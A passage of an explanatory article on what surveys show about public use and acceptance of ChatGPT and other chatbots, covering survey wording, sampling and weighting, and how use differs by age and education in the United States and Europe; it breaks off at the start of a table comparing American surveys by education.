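# Public acceptance of ChatGPT by age, education and knowledge of AI: what the surveys show

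## What do surveys measure when they ask about ChatGPT?

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed or spoken requests in ordinary language. The US company OpenAI released it to the public in November 2022. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot are also chatbots, and all three are examples of generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content. Since early 2023, pollsters and academic researchers in many countries have asked people whether they know these programs, use them, would be willing to use them and approve of them. The answers differ a good deal by age, education and knowledge of AI. They also depend heavily on the exact questions and on who was surveyed.

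Surveys ask both whether people know of ChatGPT and whether they use it, and awareness can grow much faster than use. *People's awareness and acceptance of ChatGPT in Germany* (Kero, Akyürek and Flaßhoff, 2023) reports on two waves of an opinion monitor called MeMo:KI, each with a little over 1,000 internet users. About 28% knew of ChatGPT in late January 2023, and about 46% did by mid-March. In January, 11% had tried it at least once or used it regularly. There is no sign that this share grew along with awareness, since about 103 people rated ChatGPT as users in January and about 94 did in March. A different firm ran each wave, so some of the change may come from the switch.

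### Awareness, use, intention, acceptance and trust

Awareness is the easiest thing to measure. *Americans and AI 2026*, a study by the US polling organisation Pew Research Center (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), asked US adults how much they had heard about AI chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. In February 2026, 44% said a lot, 43% a little and 13% nothing at all.

Use means having used a tool, either ever or within some stated period. Until 2025, Pew asked "Have you ever used ChatGPT?", which counts a person who typed one question in 2023 and never came back. Other researchers set a time limit, as in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), which measured how often people used a generative AI product "In the past 30 days". To measure regular use, Pew asks chatbot users "About how often" they use one, with answers from almost constantly to less often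 than several times a week. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) combined awareness and use in a single question. Their Swiss respondents picked one of five statements, ranging from never having heard of ChatGPT to using it regularly.

Intention is a stated willingness or plan to use a tool in the future. Pew asks how likely people are to use a chatbot "in the next 12 months", but asks only people who do not use one now. The answers therefore leave out the intentions of current users, who make up half the public.

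Acceptance means considering a given use of AI acceptable, whether or not one uses AI oneself. Baumann and colleagues asked "How acceptable would it be for you" if an AI system made each of seven decisions, including whether to grant a loan or release a prisoner. None of the seven involves ChatGPT. A person may well use a chatbot every day and still object to AI deciding whether to release a prisoner. The term is ambiguous because many researchers also use "acceptance" to mean willingness to use a technology, which is closer to intention.

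Surveys also measure trust, which Baumann and colleagues treat as something that can lead to acceptance rather than as acceptance itself. The *AI questionnaire* (2025) from the Angus Reid Institute, a Canadian polling organisation, includes the question "How trustworthy do you consider the information you receive from AI platforms?" The institute put this question only to people who use AI privately, so the results leave out anyone who avoids AI because they distrust it.

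Perceived usefulness is the belief that a tool would help a person do things better or faster. Perceived fairness is the belief that an AI system's outputs or decisions are unbiased and treat people justly. AI knowledge is what people know about AI. Researchers measure it by awareness, self-ratings or a test with right answers, and these measures can give different results.

### The American totals in 2026

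In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of US adults use chatbots and 44% use ChatGPT. They found that 24% use a chatbot daily, including 4% who do so almost constantly. Another quarter use one less than daily, and 51% do not use one.

Even within this one survey, the answers depend on whether the question asks about AI or chatbots. When Pew asked how often people interact with artificial intelligence, 66% answered several times a week or more, compared with 34% for chatbots. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* cites a late-2024 study by Gallup and Telescope in which about 99% of Americans used at least one product with AI features in a week, but only 36% realised that such products use AI. Answers to a question about "using AI" therefore depend partly on what people think counts as AI. This is less of a problem when the question names ChatGPT.

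Pew surveyed members of its American Trends Panel, a standing group of adults it recruits by post. It draws addresses at random from the US Postal Service's delivery file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and invites the adult in each household whose birthday comes next. For the February survey, Pew approached 5,854 panel members and 5,119 answered, 4,930 online and 189 by telephone, in English or Spanish.

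That is a response rate of 87%, but it leaves out everyone who never joined the panel. Only 12% responded to the recruitment surveys. Of those whom Pew then invited, 74% agreed to join, and 40% of those who joined were still active when the survey began. Multiplying the four rates gives a cumulative response rate of about 3%. Pew's claim to represent the country therefore rests on inviting people at random and correcting the results afterwards.

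The full sample has a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, which means that in 95 of 100 such samples, chance alone would move a result no further than that from the true figure. Smaller groups have larger margins, 4.3 points for the 723 respondents under 30 and 3.0 points for the 1,290 aged 65 and over. The margin for the difference between these two groups is about 5 points (the square root of the sum of their squared margins), so a smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

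Pew also changed its wording in 2026, which makes the trend harder to interpret. The share of all adults it reported as using ChatGPT rose from 18% in July 2023 to 23% in early 2024, 34% in early 2025 and 44% in February 2026. Through 2025, Pew asked only people who had heard at least a little about ChatGPT whether they had ever used it, and counted everyone else as not having used it. In 2026, it showed all respondents a short list of chatbots that included ChatGPT and asked which of them they "ever use".

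The change to the present tense leaves out people who tried ChatGPT once and gave up, which should lower the figure. A list of brand names might help some people remember using it and raise the figure. The ten-point rise in the last year is probably real, since the change of tense should have reduced it, but its exact size is uncertain. The rise for chatbots in general, from 33% who had ever used one in August 2024 to 49% who "ever use" one now, is also probably real but uncertain in size. In the longer run, a present-tense figure can fall as people stop using a product, which the older kind of figure can hardly do because it includes everyone who has ever tried it.

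### Who answers, and what weighting can repair

Researchers draw a probability sample at random from a list covering nearly the whole population, as Pew does with addresses. Most commercial and much academic polling does not use probability samples. In a quota panel, a firm accepts volunteers who have signed up to answer surveys online, often for small rewards, until it has the right number of men and women, young and old people, and so on. The resulting sample matches the population on the characteristics covered by the quotas, but it matches on others only if the volunteers happen to be typical.

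Student samples are even easier to collect and even less representative of the public. In a spring 2026 survey at one university, described in the blog post *Research paper* (2026), 84% of students used generative AI at least once a week. The closest comparable figure in Pew's survey is 34% of adults using a chatbot several times a week or more. Student data can still help show how beliefs relate to use, but they can't be used to estimate how common use is among the public.

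Researchers usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting it. If graduates make up half the respondents but a third of the population, they count each graduate for less and each non-graduate for more until the shares match. Pew weights on age, education, race, region, party, frequency of internet use and several other traits. Weighting works to the extent that, within each group, the people who answered resemble those who did not. If the 70-year-olds on an online panel are unusually fond of computers, giving them more weight increases the error. Weighting also cannot make up for people who are missing from the sample altogether, as Germans who never go online are from the MeMo:KI survey.

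Weighting also fails when the answers are false. SSRS, the firm that conducts Pew's interviews, explains in *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help* that weights can often reduce the bias that comes from who volunteers, but cannot correct for people who answer insincerely to collect a reward. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) describes a test in which 11,114 American volunteers answered four trap questions, including whether they used Fizzypress, an invented social network, and whether they had visited the International Space Station. About 18% said yes to at least one. These false answers were especially common among respondents who gave their age as 18 to 29, many of whom were probably lying about their age too.

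This pattern is a problem for surveys about ChatGPT because a person who claims to be 25 and says yes to everything looks like a young chatbot user. In Mercer's unscreened sample, 7% said yes to at least ten of 15 yes/no questions. Suppose that 7% of a sample always say yes. If the true rate of use among the rest is 50%, the poll will show 53.5%, which is tolerable. If the true rate is 5%, the poll will show nearly 12%. Insincere answers therefore distort results most where use is rare, as it was almost everywhere in early 2023. Screening helps. After Mercer removed everyone who fell for a trap, only 1% of those left said yes to that many questions.

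In comparisons, randomly recruited samples have been more accurate than volunteer samples. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three panels of each type, with 29,937 adults in all answering the same questions. A lecture for the Washington Statistical Society put the average error of volunteer samples for young adults at more than ten points. The best-known failure is a December 2023 volunteer poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew repeated the question on its own panel, 3% did, according to its *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*. A commentary at Good Authority reasonably cautions that one such case does not make every volunteer poll worse than every random one. The case may also be a poor guide to surveys about ChatGPT, because using ChatGPT is a far more ordinary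 thing to report than denying the Holocaust.

### Why the totals for 2023 disagree

In July 2023, 18% of all US adults and 24% of those who had heard of ChatGPT had used it, according to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans haven't used ChatGPT*. In *Gender, Age, and Technology Education Influence the Adoption and Appropriation of LLMs*, Draxler, Buschek and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,500 Americans and found that 42% had used a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Baumann and colleagues found that 45% of their respondents in Switzerland had used ChatGPT in summer 2023, including 30% who had tried it but not continued and 15% who used it regularly.

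| Survey | Date in 2023 | Respondents | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kero and colleagues, Germany | January | 1,028 internet users | Tried ChatGPT or use it regularly | 11% |
| Draxler and colleagues, US | About four months after ChatGPT's release | 1,495 volunteers (after exclusions) | Ever used any language model | 42% |
| Pew Research Center, US | July | 5,057 adults from a random panel | Ever used ChatGPT | 18% |
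| Baumann and colleagues, Switzerland | July–August | 1,488 adults, with quotas | Tried ChatGPT or use it regularly | 45% |

Among surveys taken at about the same time, the widest disagreement is within the United States. The survey dates don't explain the gap. Draxler and colleagues found higher use than Pew's July survey did, although they ran theirs earlier, when use should have been lower. An earlier Pew survey, run in March 2023 at nearly the same time as theirs, found that only 14% of adults had used ChatGPT for entertainment, learning or work, according to infoDOCKET's *Pew Research* (2023).

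Wording explains some of the gap. Draxler and colleagues explained what a language model is, listed examples including Microsoft's Bing search engine and Google's Bard, and then asked whether people had ever used one, so their question covered more than ChatGPT. But in 2026, with many more rivals on the market, counting every chatbot instead of ChatGPT alone raises Pew's total only from 44% to 49%. The same change is unlikely to have added 28 points in the spring of 2023.

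Draxler and colleagues recruited their sample through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and matched it to the population on age, gender and ethnicity but not on education. Some 56% had at least a bachelor's degree, a much higher share than among American adults as a whole. Education is probably not the only way the sample differed from the population. Among respondents aged 65 and over, 29% had used a language model. In Pew's July survey, 5% of people that age who had heard of ChatGPT had used it. Older people who do paid studies online evidently differ from other older people, and matching on age doesn't correct for that.

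The Swiss figure has similar weaknesses. Baumann and colleagues weighted their main results but not the ChatGPT figures, and 47% of the respondents had a university degree. Two-thirds of the 45% who had used ChatGPT had only tried it. The Swiss may have been somewhat more likely than Americans to have used the program, but the samples differ too much to infer the size of the gap from the 45% and Pew's 18% from the same summer.

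### Do people admit to using AI?

All of these figures are self-reported, so they may be affected by social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, looked for this bias by asking 338 students about their own use of AI and then about their peers' use. The reasoning is that people who won't admit to doing something will still report that their peers do it. About 60% said they used AI themselves, and about 90% said their peers did.

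The researchers also surveyed other undergraduates, who mostly attributed the gap to shame and the fear of seeming incompetent. Imas argued in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025) that the true figure is therefore much nearer to 90%, while acknowledging that no one had records of what the students did.

Another explanation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that students may overestimate how much their peers use AI. The Hechinger Report compares this to how students overestimate their peers' drinking. According to the same article, 90% believed that "the average student" on campus uses AI. If 60% of students do, then the average student is a user, and everyone could truthfully say so. The two figures would then be estimates of different things, and they could differ without any dishonesty.

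Other evidence on students is mixed. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) interviewed 19 computing students, most of whom hid their AI use from classmates and teachers, some by closing tabs or dimming the screen. But students who hide their AI use from a teacher may still report it in an anonymous survey. In the pilot study *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), more than a quarter of the students admitted in an anonymous survey to cheating with AI-generated code, but of the 15 who were offered an interview about it, only one accepted.

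So students probably under-report their AI use to some extent, but the amount is unknown, and the 30-point gap should not be added to a national figure as a correction. Most of Pew's respondents answer online without an interviewer, and most are not students with a plagiarism policy to worry about. Imas expects people to over-report their use in workplaces where managers want staff to use AI. There is also no reliable way to remove the bias. In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn that techniques for encouraging honest answers can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive. Under-reporting distorts comparisons between groups when one group hides more than another. If young people in education are the most embarrassed about AI, surveys understate their lead over everyone else.

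### Three ways to state a gap

Two groups' rates can be compared by subtracting one from the other, which gives the percentage-point gap, or by dividing one by the other, which gives the ratio gap. Suppose that 20% of graduates and 5% of non-graduates use chatbots in one year, and that some years later the rates are 60% and 30%. The percentage-point gap has grown from 15 to 30, even though the ratio has fallen from 4 to 2.

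| | Graduates | Non-graduates | Percentage-point gap | Ratio gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 20% | 5% | 15 | 4.0 | 4.75 |
| Later | 60% | 30% | 30 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

The percentage-point gap has doubled while the ratio gap has halved, so a newspaper could correctly report that the divide is widening or that it is closing, depending on which measure it used. The point gap is how many more people per hundred use chatbots in one group than in the other. The ratio is how many times as common use is in the faster-adopting group as in the slower one. It tends to be large when a technology is new and few people in the slower group have tried it. As the faster group approaches 100%, the ratio must shrink if the slower group keeps gaining.

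The odds of use are the number of users for each non-user, or p/(1 − p) for a rate p. At 20% there is one user for every four non-users, so the odds are 0.25. At 5% there is one for every nineteen, so the odds are 1/19, or about 0.053. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second, which is 4.75. Researchers report odds ratios because logistic regression, the standard method for yes/no outcomes, produces them directly, and because counting non-users instead of users simply inverts the result. The plain ratio lacks this property. In the example, the ratio gap in use shrinks, but the ratio gap in non-use grows, as non-graduates go from being 1.2 times as likely as graduates not to use chatbots to being 1.75 times as likely. Odds ratios are also easy to misread. In the later figures, graduates are twice as likely as non-graduates to use a chatbot, although the odds ratio is 3.5.

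## How much does age matter, and is the gap closing?

In every Pew survey since 2023, young Americans have been more likely than older ones to use ChatGPT, and use has grown at all ages. Gottfried and colleagues report the share of four age groups who had ever used it by 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the share who were using it in 2026. The last three columns compare adults under 30 with those aged 65 and over.

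| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Percentage-point gap | Ratio gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% | 29 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| 2024 | 43% | 27% | 17% | 6% | 37 | 7.2 | 11.8 |
| 2025 | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% | 48 | 5.8 | 12.4 |
| 2026 | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% | 42 | 3.2 | 6.7 |

From 2023 to 2025, ChatGPT adoption rose from 33% to 58% among under-30s and from 4% to 10% among over-65s, so the gap grew from 29 to 48 percentage points. But the older group's rate multiplied by two and a half while the younger group's did not quite double, so the ratio between them fell from about 8 to about 6. The odds ratio stayed near 12 throughout. This pattern would arise if both groups were following the same S-shaped adoption curve and the older group had started later. Records of Americans' browsing at home also show the age gap widening through the end of 2024.

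In 2026 all three measures fell. The fall in the point gap is the least certain. The gap narrowed by six points, but chance alone could move it by nearly seven from one survey to the next if the 2025 survey had margins of error like those of 2026. Pew's new wording may also have narrowed the gap. Leaving out people who had stopped using ChatGPT lowers the figure mainly among the young, who were far more likely to have tried it. Asking everyone the question could raise the figure mainly among older people, who have heard less about chatbots.

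The near-doubling among the over-65s, from 10% to 19%, is too large to be chance, so the fall in the ratio is probably real.

The figures for all chatbots are another reason to be cautious about the point gap. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports that in August 2024, 55% of under-30s and 12% of over-65s had used a chatbot, and that 66% and 23% use one now. Both groups gained 11 points, so the gap stayed at 43 points, while the ratio between the two percentages fell from 4.6 to 2.9. The wording of this question also changed, but it seems safest to say that the American point gap has stopped growing, and that it is too early to say it is closing.

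People in their 30s and 40s have nearly caught up with the youngest adults. The share who use chatbots rose from 41% to 61%, narrowing the gap with under-30s from 14 points to five, which is about as large a gap as chance could produce. They are also just as likely to use one daily (34%, against 31% of under-30s). Under-30s keep a small lead on ChatGPT itself, but slightly more people in their 30s and 40s use Gemini and Copilot, so a survey that asks only about ChatGPT overstates young people's lead in chatbot use. The large differences now begin at age 50. Some 63% of adults under 50 use a chatbot, compared with 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those 65 and older.

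### The gap in Europe

Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, asks about generative AI of any kind and counts people who used it in the previous three months. In 2025, 63.8% of people aged 16 to 24 had used it, compared with 32.7% of everyone aged 16 to 74, according to Watanabe's *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026). This comparison understates the age gap because the total includes the young. Among people aged 65 to 74, the rate was only 7%, 57 points below the youngest group (Eurostat, *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals*, 2026). Across the 38 mostly rich countries of the OECD, more than a third of people used generative AI in 2025, so the EU's overall rate was not unusual (Trindade Pereira and Dumitru, 2026).

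Use then jumped in 2026 in the countries with newer figures. In Norway, which already had the highest rate in Europe, it rose from 54% to 69% of people aged 16 to 79, and nine in ten of those aged 16 to 24 now use generative AI, according to NRK's *Sju av ti nordmenn bruker kunstig intelligens* (2026). Latvia, Finland and the Czech Republic have figures for old people as well. The Latvian and Finnish figures come from the national statistics offices, in Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Mākslīgo intelektu izmanto jau vairāk nekā puse interneta lietotāju Latvijā* (2026) and Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyn käyttö yleistynyt nopeasti* (2026). Sedlák's *Mladí bez ní nedají ránu a přidávají se i senioři* reports the Czech office's results. The 2025 rate for young Czechs is Eurostat's, from Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus youth among top AI users as generative tools surge in 2025* (2026).

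| Country | Ages 16–24, 2025 and 2026 | Oldest group, 2025 and 2026 | Percentage-point gap | Ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia (internet users only) | 72.7%, 91.3% | Ages 65–74: 5.7%, 18.4% | 67, then 73 | 12.8, then 5.0 |
| Finland | 67%, 85% | Ages 75–89: 4%, just over 10% | 63, then about 74 | 17, then about 8 |
| Czechia | 78.5%, 90% | Ages 65 and over: 4%, 17% | About 75, then 73 | 20, then about 5 |

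In all three countries the rate among the oldest group more than doubled in a year, and in Czechia it quadrupled, so the ratio between young and old fell sharply. The gap in percentage points still widened in Latvia and Finland, because young people there gained even more points, and it hardly changed in Czechia. But young Latvians have less than nine points left to gain, so a rise of nine points or more among older Latvians must narrow the gap.

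In Latvia, as in the United States, middle-aged people are catching up first. Use among people aged 45 to 54 rose from 27.0% to 56.1%, and their gap with the youngest group narrowed from 46 percentage points to 35. The gap also narrowed for people aged 35 to 44 and 55 to 64. Only the oldest group fell further behind in percentage points, and its true gap is wider than the table suggests because the percentages cover only internet users. About 78% of Latvians aged 65 to 74 use the internet regularly, so only about 14% of everyone that age used AI.

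The European rates for young people are much higher than the American ones, but the surveys define young people differently. Pew includes Americans aged 25 to 29, while the European group includes 16- and 17-year-olds and therefore a larger share of pupils and students. In Latvia, 95.8% of those in education use AI. The European question also covers tools other than chatbots.

### What people of different ages use chatbots for

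Much of young Europeans' use of generative AI is for school and university. In 2025, 39.3% of people aged 16 to 24 in the EU had used it for formal education, compared with 9.4% of everyone aged 16 to 74, according to Cyprus Mail. The rates for work were almost the same, at 15.8% and 15.1%. Eurostat says this is because many young people are not in the labour market yet. It also reports that more than half of generative AI users aged 25 to 64 use it for work.

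Studying accounts for only part of young people's AI use. In Latvia in 2026, 59.1% of internet users aged 16 to 24 used AI for learning, while 78.6% used it for private purposes.

American adults under 50 are more likely than older ones to use chatbots for each of the nine purposes in Pew's 2026 survey, partly because more of them use chatbots at all. Dividing each rate by the share of the age group that uses chatbots gives the rate among users, and there the pattern by age is different.

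| Purpose | All adults under 30 | All adults 65+ | Users under 30 (approx.) | Users 65+ (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 54% | 20% | 82% | 87% |
| Medical advice | 27% | 11% | 41% | 48% |
| News | 15% | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| Fun or entertainment | 33% | 7% | 50% | 30% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 34% | 5% | 52% | 22% |
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 2% | 30% | 9% |

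Older people who use chatbots are as likely as young users to search for information with them, at least as likely to ask for medical advice, and possibly more likely to get news. The age groups differ more on entertainment, images and, above all, emotional support. About three in ten young users have sought emotional support from a chatbot, compared with fewer than one in ten of the oldest users. People in their 30s and 40s fall in between on emotional support, at 13% of all adults that age, but match the under-30s on search (53%) and images (34%).

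Employed Americans aged 30 to 49 are now about as likely as those under 30 to use chatbots for work tasks, with 41% of the younger group and 43% of the older group doing so. A year earlier, Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* (2025) reported that 38% and 30%, respectively, used ChatGPT at work. Some of the rise comes from counting all chatbots, but the broader count would have to raise the older group's figure much more than the younger group's to explain the whole change.

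The age gap is smaller when AI appears without anyone asking for it. Many search engines now put an AI-written summary above their results, and Pew Research Center found that 72% of under-30s and 38% of over-65s read these at least sometimes. Under-30s are therefore about 1.9 times as likely as over-65s to read the summaries, compared with nearly 3 times as likely to use chatbots.

### Do jobs and schooling explain the gap?

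If people use chatbots mainly for essays and office work, the age gap could simply reflect that young people are more likely to be studying and most people over 65 have retired. A crude test is to look only at people in paid work. Among employed Americans, 41% of under-30s use chatbots for work, compared with 29% of those aged 50 to 64 and 18% of those 65 and over. Retirement cannot explain this difference, although older workers may have different kinds of jobs. In Latvia, overall use differs little between the employed (62.6%) and the unemployed (57.2%).

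A regression can estimate how much a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old would differ if they had the same education, occupation and so on. Suh and Oh (2026) did this for South Korea in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. The two Bank of Korea economists surveyed 5,512 employed people aged 15 to 64 in May and June 2025 and found that 51.8% had used generative AI for their work.

In Korea, a large age gap remains among workers with similar jobs and schooling. In a model that holds constant education, occupation, industry, income, wealth, working hours, firm size and several other characteristics, workers in their 20s were 31.6 percentage points more likely to have adopted generative AI than workers in their 50s. The lead was 22.6 points for those in their 30s and 13.8 points for those in their 40s. Workers aged 60 to 64 did not differ detectably from those in their 50s.

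The exact size of the gap is less certain. The model also holds years of work experience constant, but no 25-year-old has as much experience as a typical 55-year-old, so the estimate relies on extrapolation. The respondents came from a web panel, whose older members are probably more comfortable with technology than other Koreans their age. If so, the true gap is larger than the estimate.

Use of generative AI differed by age, but among users, Suh and Oh found no detectable difference between age groups in the share of working time saved. Younger users reported larger increases in output, with a gap of about six percentage points between workers in their 20s and those in their 50s. These are workers' own estimates, and younger workers may simply be more impressed by the tools.

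Evidence from Spain is similar. Suárez and García-Mariñoso (2025) used logistic regressions to analyse a nationwide survey of chatbot use. According to Watanabe's summary, older people lagged behind in use, as did women and people with less education.

Adjusting for education is awkward when a survey includes teenagers. European statistics classify people by the highest level of education they have completed, so a 17-year-old still at school counts as having low education. Holding education constant then means comparing that pupil, who almost certainly uses AI, with a 70-year-old who left school early and probably doesn't. This can make the adjusted age gap larger than the raw one. The Korean survey largely avoids this problem because it covers only people with jobs.

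### Age, cohort and period

An age gap that remains after every adjustment could still have different causes. An age effect comes from how old people are or their stage of life. A cohort effect comes from when people were born and stays with them as they get older. The usual example is having grown up with computers. A period effect reaches people of all ages at about the same time, for example when chatbots improve or a popular app adds one.

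Whether the age gap closes depends on why young people use chatbots more. If they do so because they are students or junior employees, many will use chatbots less later in life, and the gap will persist. If they do so because of when they were born, they will keep the habit as they age, and the gap will fade as they replace older generations.

Suh and Oh favour a cohort explanation, describing the Korean pattern as consistent with the "digital native" hypothesis that younger cohorts find new interfaces easier to learn. But a single survey would show the same pattern if the cause were age itself. For instance, older workers may have less reason to learn a new tool because they have fewer working years left to benefit from it.

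Repeating the survey every year with new respondents does not settle the matter, because a person's birth year is always the survey year minus their age. Suppose that each year of age changes the rate of use by *a* points, each later year of birth by *c* points and each passing calendar year by *p* points. Then

use = *a* × age + *c* × birth year + *p* × survey year + a constant.

Replacing birth year with survey year minus age gives

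use = (*a* − *c*) × age + (*p* + *c*) × survey year + the same constant.

We can therefore estimate *a* − *c* and *p* + *c* from the surveys, but not *a*, *p* and *c* separately. In Pew's 2026 data, ChatGPT use is 42 points lower among people in their mid-70s than among people in their mid-20s, a difference of a little over 0.8 points per year of age. This could be entirely due to ageing, with each year lowering use by 0.8 points, or entirely due to birth year, with each later year of birth raising use by 0.8 points. Any mixture of the two effects that adds up to 0.8 would fit the data equally well.

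The data are more informative about growth over time. ChatGPT use among all US adults rose by about ten points a year from July 2023 to February 2026, which is roughly *p* + *c*. If growing older does not itself make people use ChatGPT more, *c* is at most about 0.8 and *p* is at least nine, so nearly all the growth is a period effect.

Most of the people in their 30s and 40s who caught up with the young were already over 30 when ChatGPT appeared. Only those who were 27 to 29 in 2023 have since grown into this age group, and they account for about three of the 20 years it spans. Even if all of them used ChatGPT, 47% of the others would also have to use it for the group to reach the 55% that Pew found. In 2023 the rate for the whole group was 21%. Some of those who took it up after 30 had left school before most homes had the internet, so growing up with digital technology evidently isn't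 necessary for taking up chatbots, although it may help.

Separating the effects of age and cohort would take different evidence. Researchers could interview the same people for many years and see whether those who finish their studies or retire use chatbots less than people of the same age who are still studying or working. This comparison works because people of the same age finish their studies or retire at different times.

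### Young adults use AI more but expect worse from it

Americans under 30 use chatbots more than any other age group, and they are also the most pessimistic about AI. In February 2026, Pew asked Americans whether AI's impact over the next 20 years would be positive, negative or equally both. Among under-30s, 48% expected a negative impact on society and 14% a positive one, compared with 35% and 15% among people aged 65 and over.

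Some of this difference is because older people answer "not sure" more often. The table gives the share of negative answers as Gottfried and colleagues report it, then recalculated among only the people who gave an opinion.

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative for society | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
| Not sure | 8% | 12% | 12% | 21% |
| Negative for society, among those with an opinion | 52% | 44% | 43% | 44% |
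| Negative for oneself | 37% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| Not sure | 12% | 17% | 19% | 29% |
| Negative for oneself, among those with an opinion | 42% | 36% | 35% | 39% |

On society, the gap between the youngest and oldest shrinks from 13 points to eight. That is still more than chance would normally produce, but the pattern is no longer a steady decline with age. The under-30s differ from the other three groups, which are practically identical. On people's own lives, the gap between the youngest and oldest nearly disappears. Between 61% and 65% of each age group say AI is advancing too quickly.

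Leaving the "not sure" answers out of the last row may exclude some older people who had a definite view. The question had no option for people who expect AI to make no difference to them, and an 80-year-old asked about the next 20 years might well choose "not sure" for that reason.

It is uncertain why the young are more pessimistic, since these questions did not cover reasons. Politics may be part of the explanation, because Democrats are more negative than Republicans about AI's effect on society (43% against 37%). But a six-point party difference would account for less than half of the original 13-point gap, even if every adult under 30 were a Democrat and every adult over 65 a Republican.

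Having heard more about AI does not explain it either. Young adults are much more likely to have heard a lot about AI, but Americans who have heard a lot are about as likely to view its impact on society negatively as those who have heard a little (39% against 41%), and more likely to view it positively.

Part of the explanation may also be that young people have more of their working lives ahead of them, so they have more reason to worry about what AI will do to their careers. If so, the age difference should be largest in the answers about people's own lives, but among those with an opinion, it is larger in the answers about society.

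A more promising explanation is that young people have noticed drawbacks in their own use. Pew Research Center found that 25% of all adults under 30 think chatbots help their creativity and 20% think chatbots hurt it. Among those 65 and over, the shares are 10% and 2%. Among users only, about 30% of the youngest group and 9% of the oldest see harm to their creativity. However, views of chatbots' effects on productivity and personal relationships differ little by age, so young users are not more critical in general. People who already dislike AI may also be quicker to blame it for a lack of ideas.

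## How much does education matter, and how does the gap compare with the early internet's?

In the European Union, graduates are about twice as likely as everyone else to use generative AI. In the 2025 Eurostat data that Watanabe analyses, 49.0% of people with a degree or similar qualification had used it in the previous three months, compared with 25.7% of those whose highest qualification was from upper secondary school and 22.3% of those with less education. The survey covered around 330,000 people, according to Our World in Data, and its examples of generative AI included ChatGPT, Copilot and Midjourney.

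The gap between the high and low education groups is 49.0 − 22.3 = 26.7 percentage points, and the ratio is 49.0/22.3, or about 2.2. The odds of use are 0.49/0.51 = 0.96 in the high group and 0.223/0.777 = 0.29 in the low group, so the odds ratio is about 3.3. Most of the gap is between the high and medium groups, which differ by 23 points, while the medium and low groups differ by only three. The two lower groups include many people who are still studying, so these figures don't by themselves show that finishing school makes little difference and finishing university makes a large one.

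### Pupils and pensioners in the low-education group

Eurostat counts pupils as having low education and most undergraduates as having medium education, since they have not finished their courses. Trindade Pereira and Dumitru report that students are the top users of AI in all 25 EU countries with figures, and Watanabe found a median rate of 85.5% among students in 15 countries. Students therefore raise the rates of the two lower groups and make the education gap look smaller than it is among people who have left education.

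In Czechia, the low-education group even uses AI more than the population as a whole (47.2% against 35.4%). The high-education group is also above the average, so the medium group must be below it and use AI less than the low group. The same is true of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Watanabe suggests that pupils are the reason but does not test this. If 85% of pupils and 10% of the others in the Czech low group use AI, pupils would have to make up about half the group to produce a rate of 47.2%. They may well do so, because few Czech adults lack an upper secondary qualification.

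| | Everyone | Low education | High education | Percentage-point gap | Ratio gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 32.7% | 22.3% | 49.0% | 26.7 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Estonia | 46.6% | 47.6% | 54.7% | 7.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Czechia | 35.4% | 47.2% | 55.8% | 8.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Greece | 44.1% | 18.9% | 66.4% | 47.5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Portugal | 38.7% | 14.6% | 63.4% | 48.8 | 4.3 | 10.1 |
| Malta | 46.5% | 14.9% | 71.5% | 56.6 | 4.8 | 14.3 |

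Young people's habits cannot explain why the gaps in Greece, Portugal and Malta are several times wider. Business Forum's *Eurostat* (2026) gives almost the same rate of use among people aged 16 to 24 in Greece (83.5%) and Estonia (82.8%), but the low-education group's rate is 18.9% in Greece and 47.6% in Estonia. The difference must come mostly from the group's other members. In southern Europe they probably include many older people who left school early, when that was common, and few older people anywhere use AI. The wide gaps in Portugal and Malta are therefore partly age gaps, while pupils in the low-education group make the Czech and Estonian gaps look narrow.

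### The gap in the United States

The American gap is also wide, and it does not depend on how pupils are classified, because the surveys cover only adults. In early 2025, Pew Research Center found that 52% of adults with a postgraduate degree and 51% of those with only a bachelor's degree had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 33% of those with some college education and 18% of those with a high school education or less. Differences by education remain among employed adults, a group that leaves out most students and pensioners. In this group, 45% of those with a postgraduate degree had used ChatGPT for work, as had 36% of those with a bachelor's degree, 25% of those with some college and 17% of those with high school or less.

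Other American surveys from 2025 covered AI more broadly. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) and the Brookings survey both use AmeriSpeak, a randomly recruited panel run by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports whether respondents or anyone in their household had used AI.

| Survey | What counted as use | High school | Some college | Bachelor's or more | Percentage-point gap | Ratio gap |
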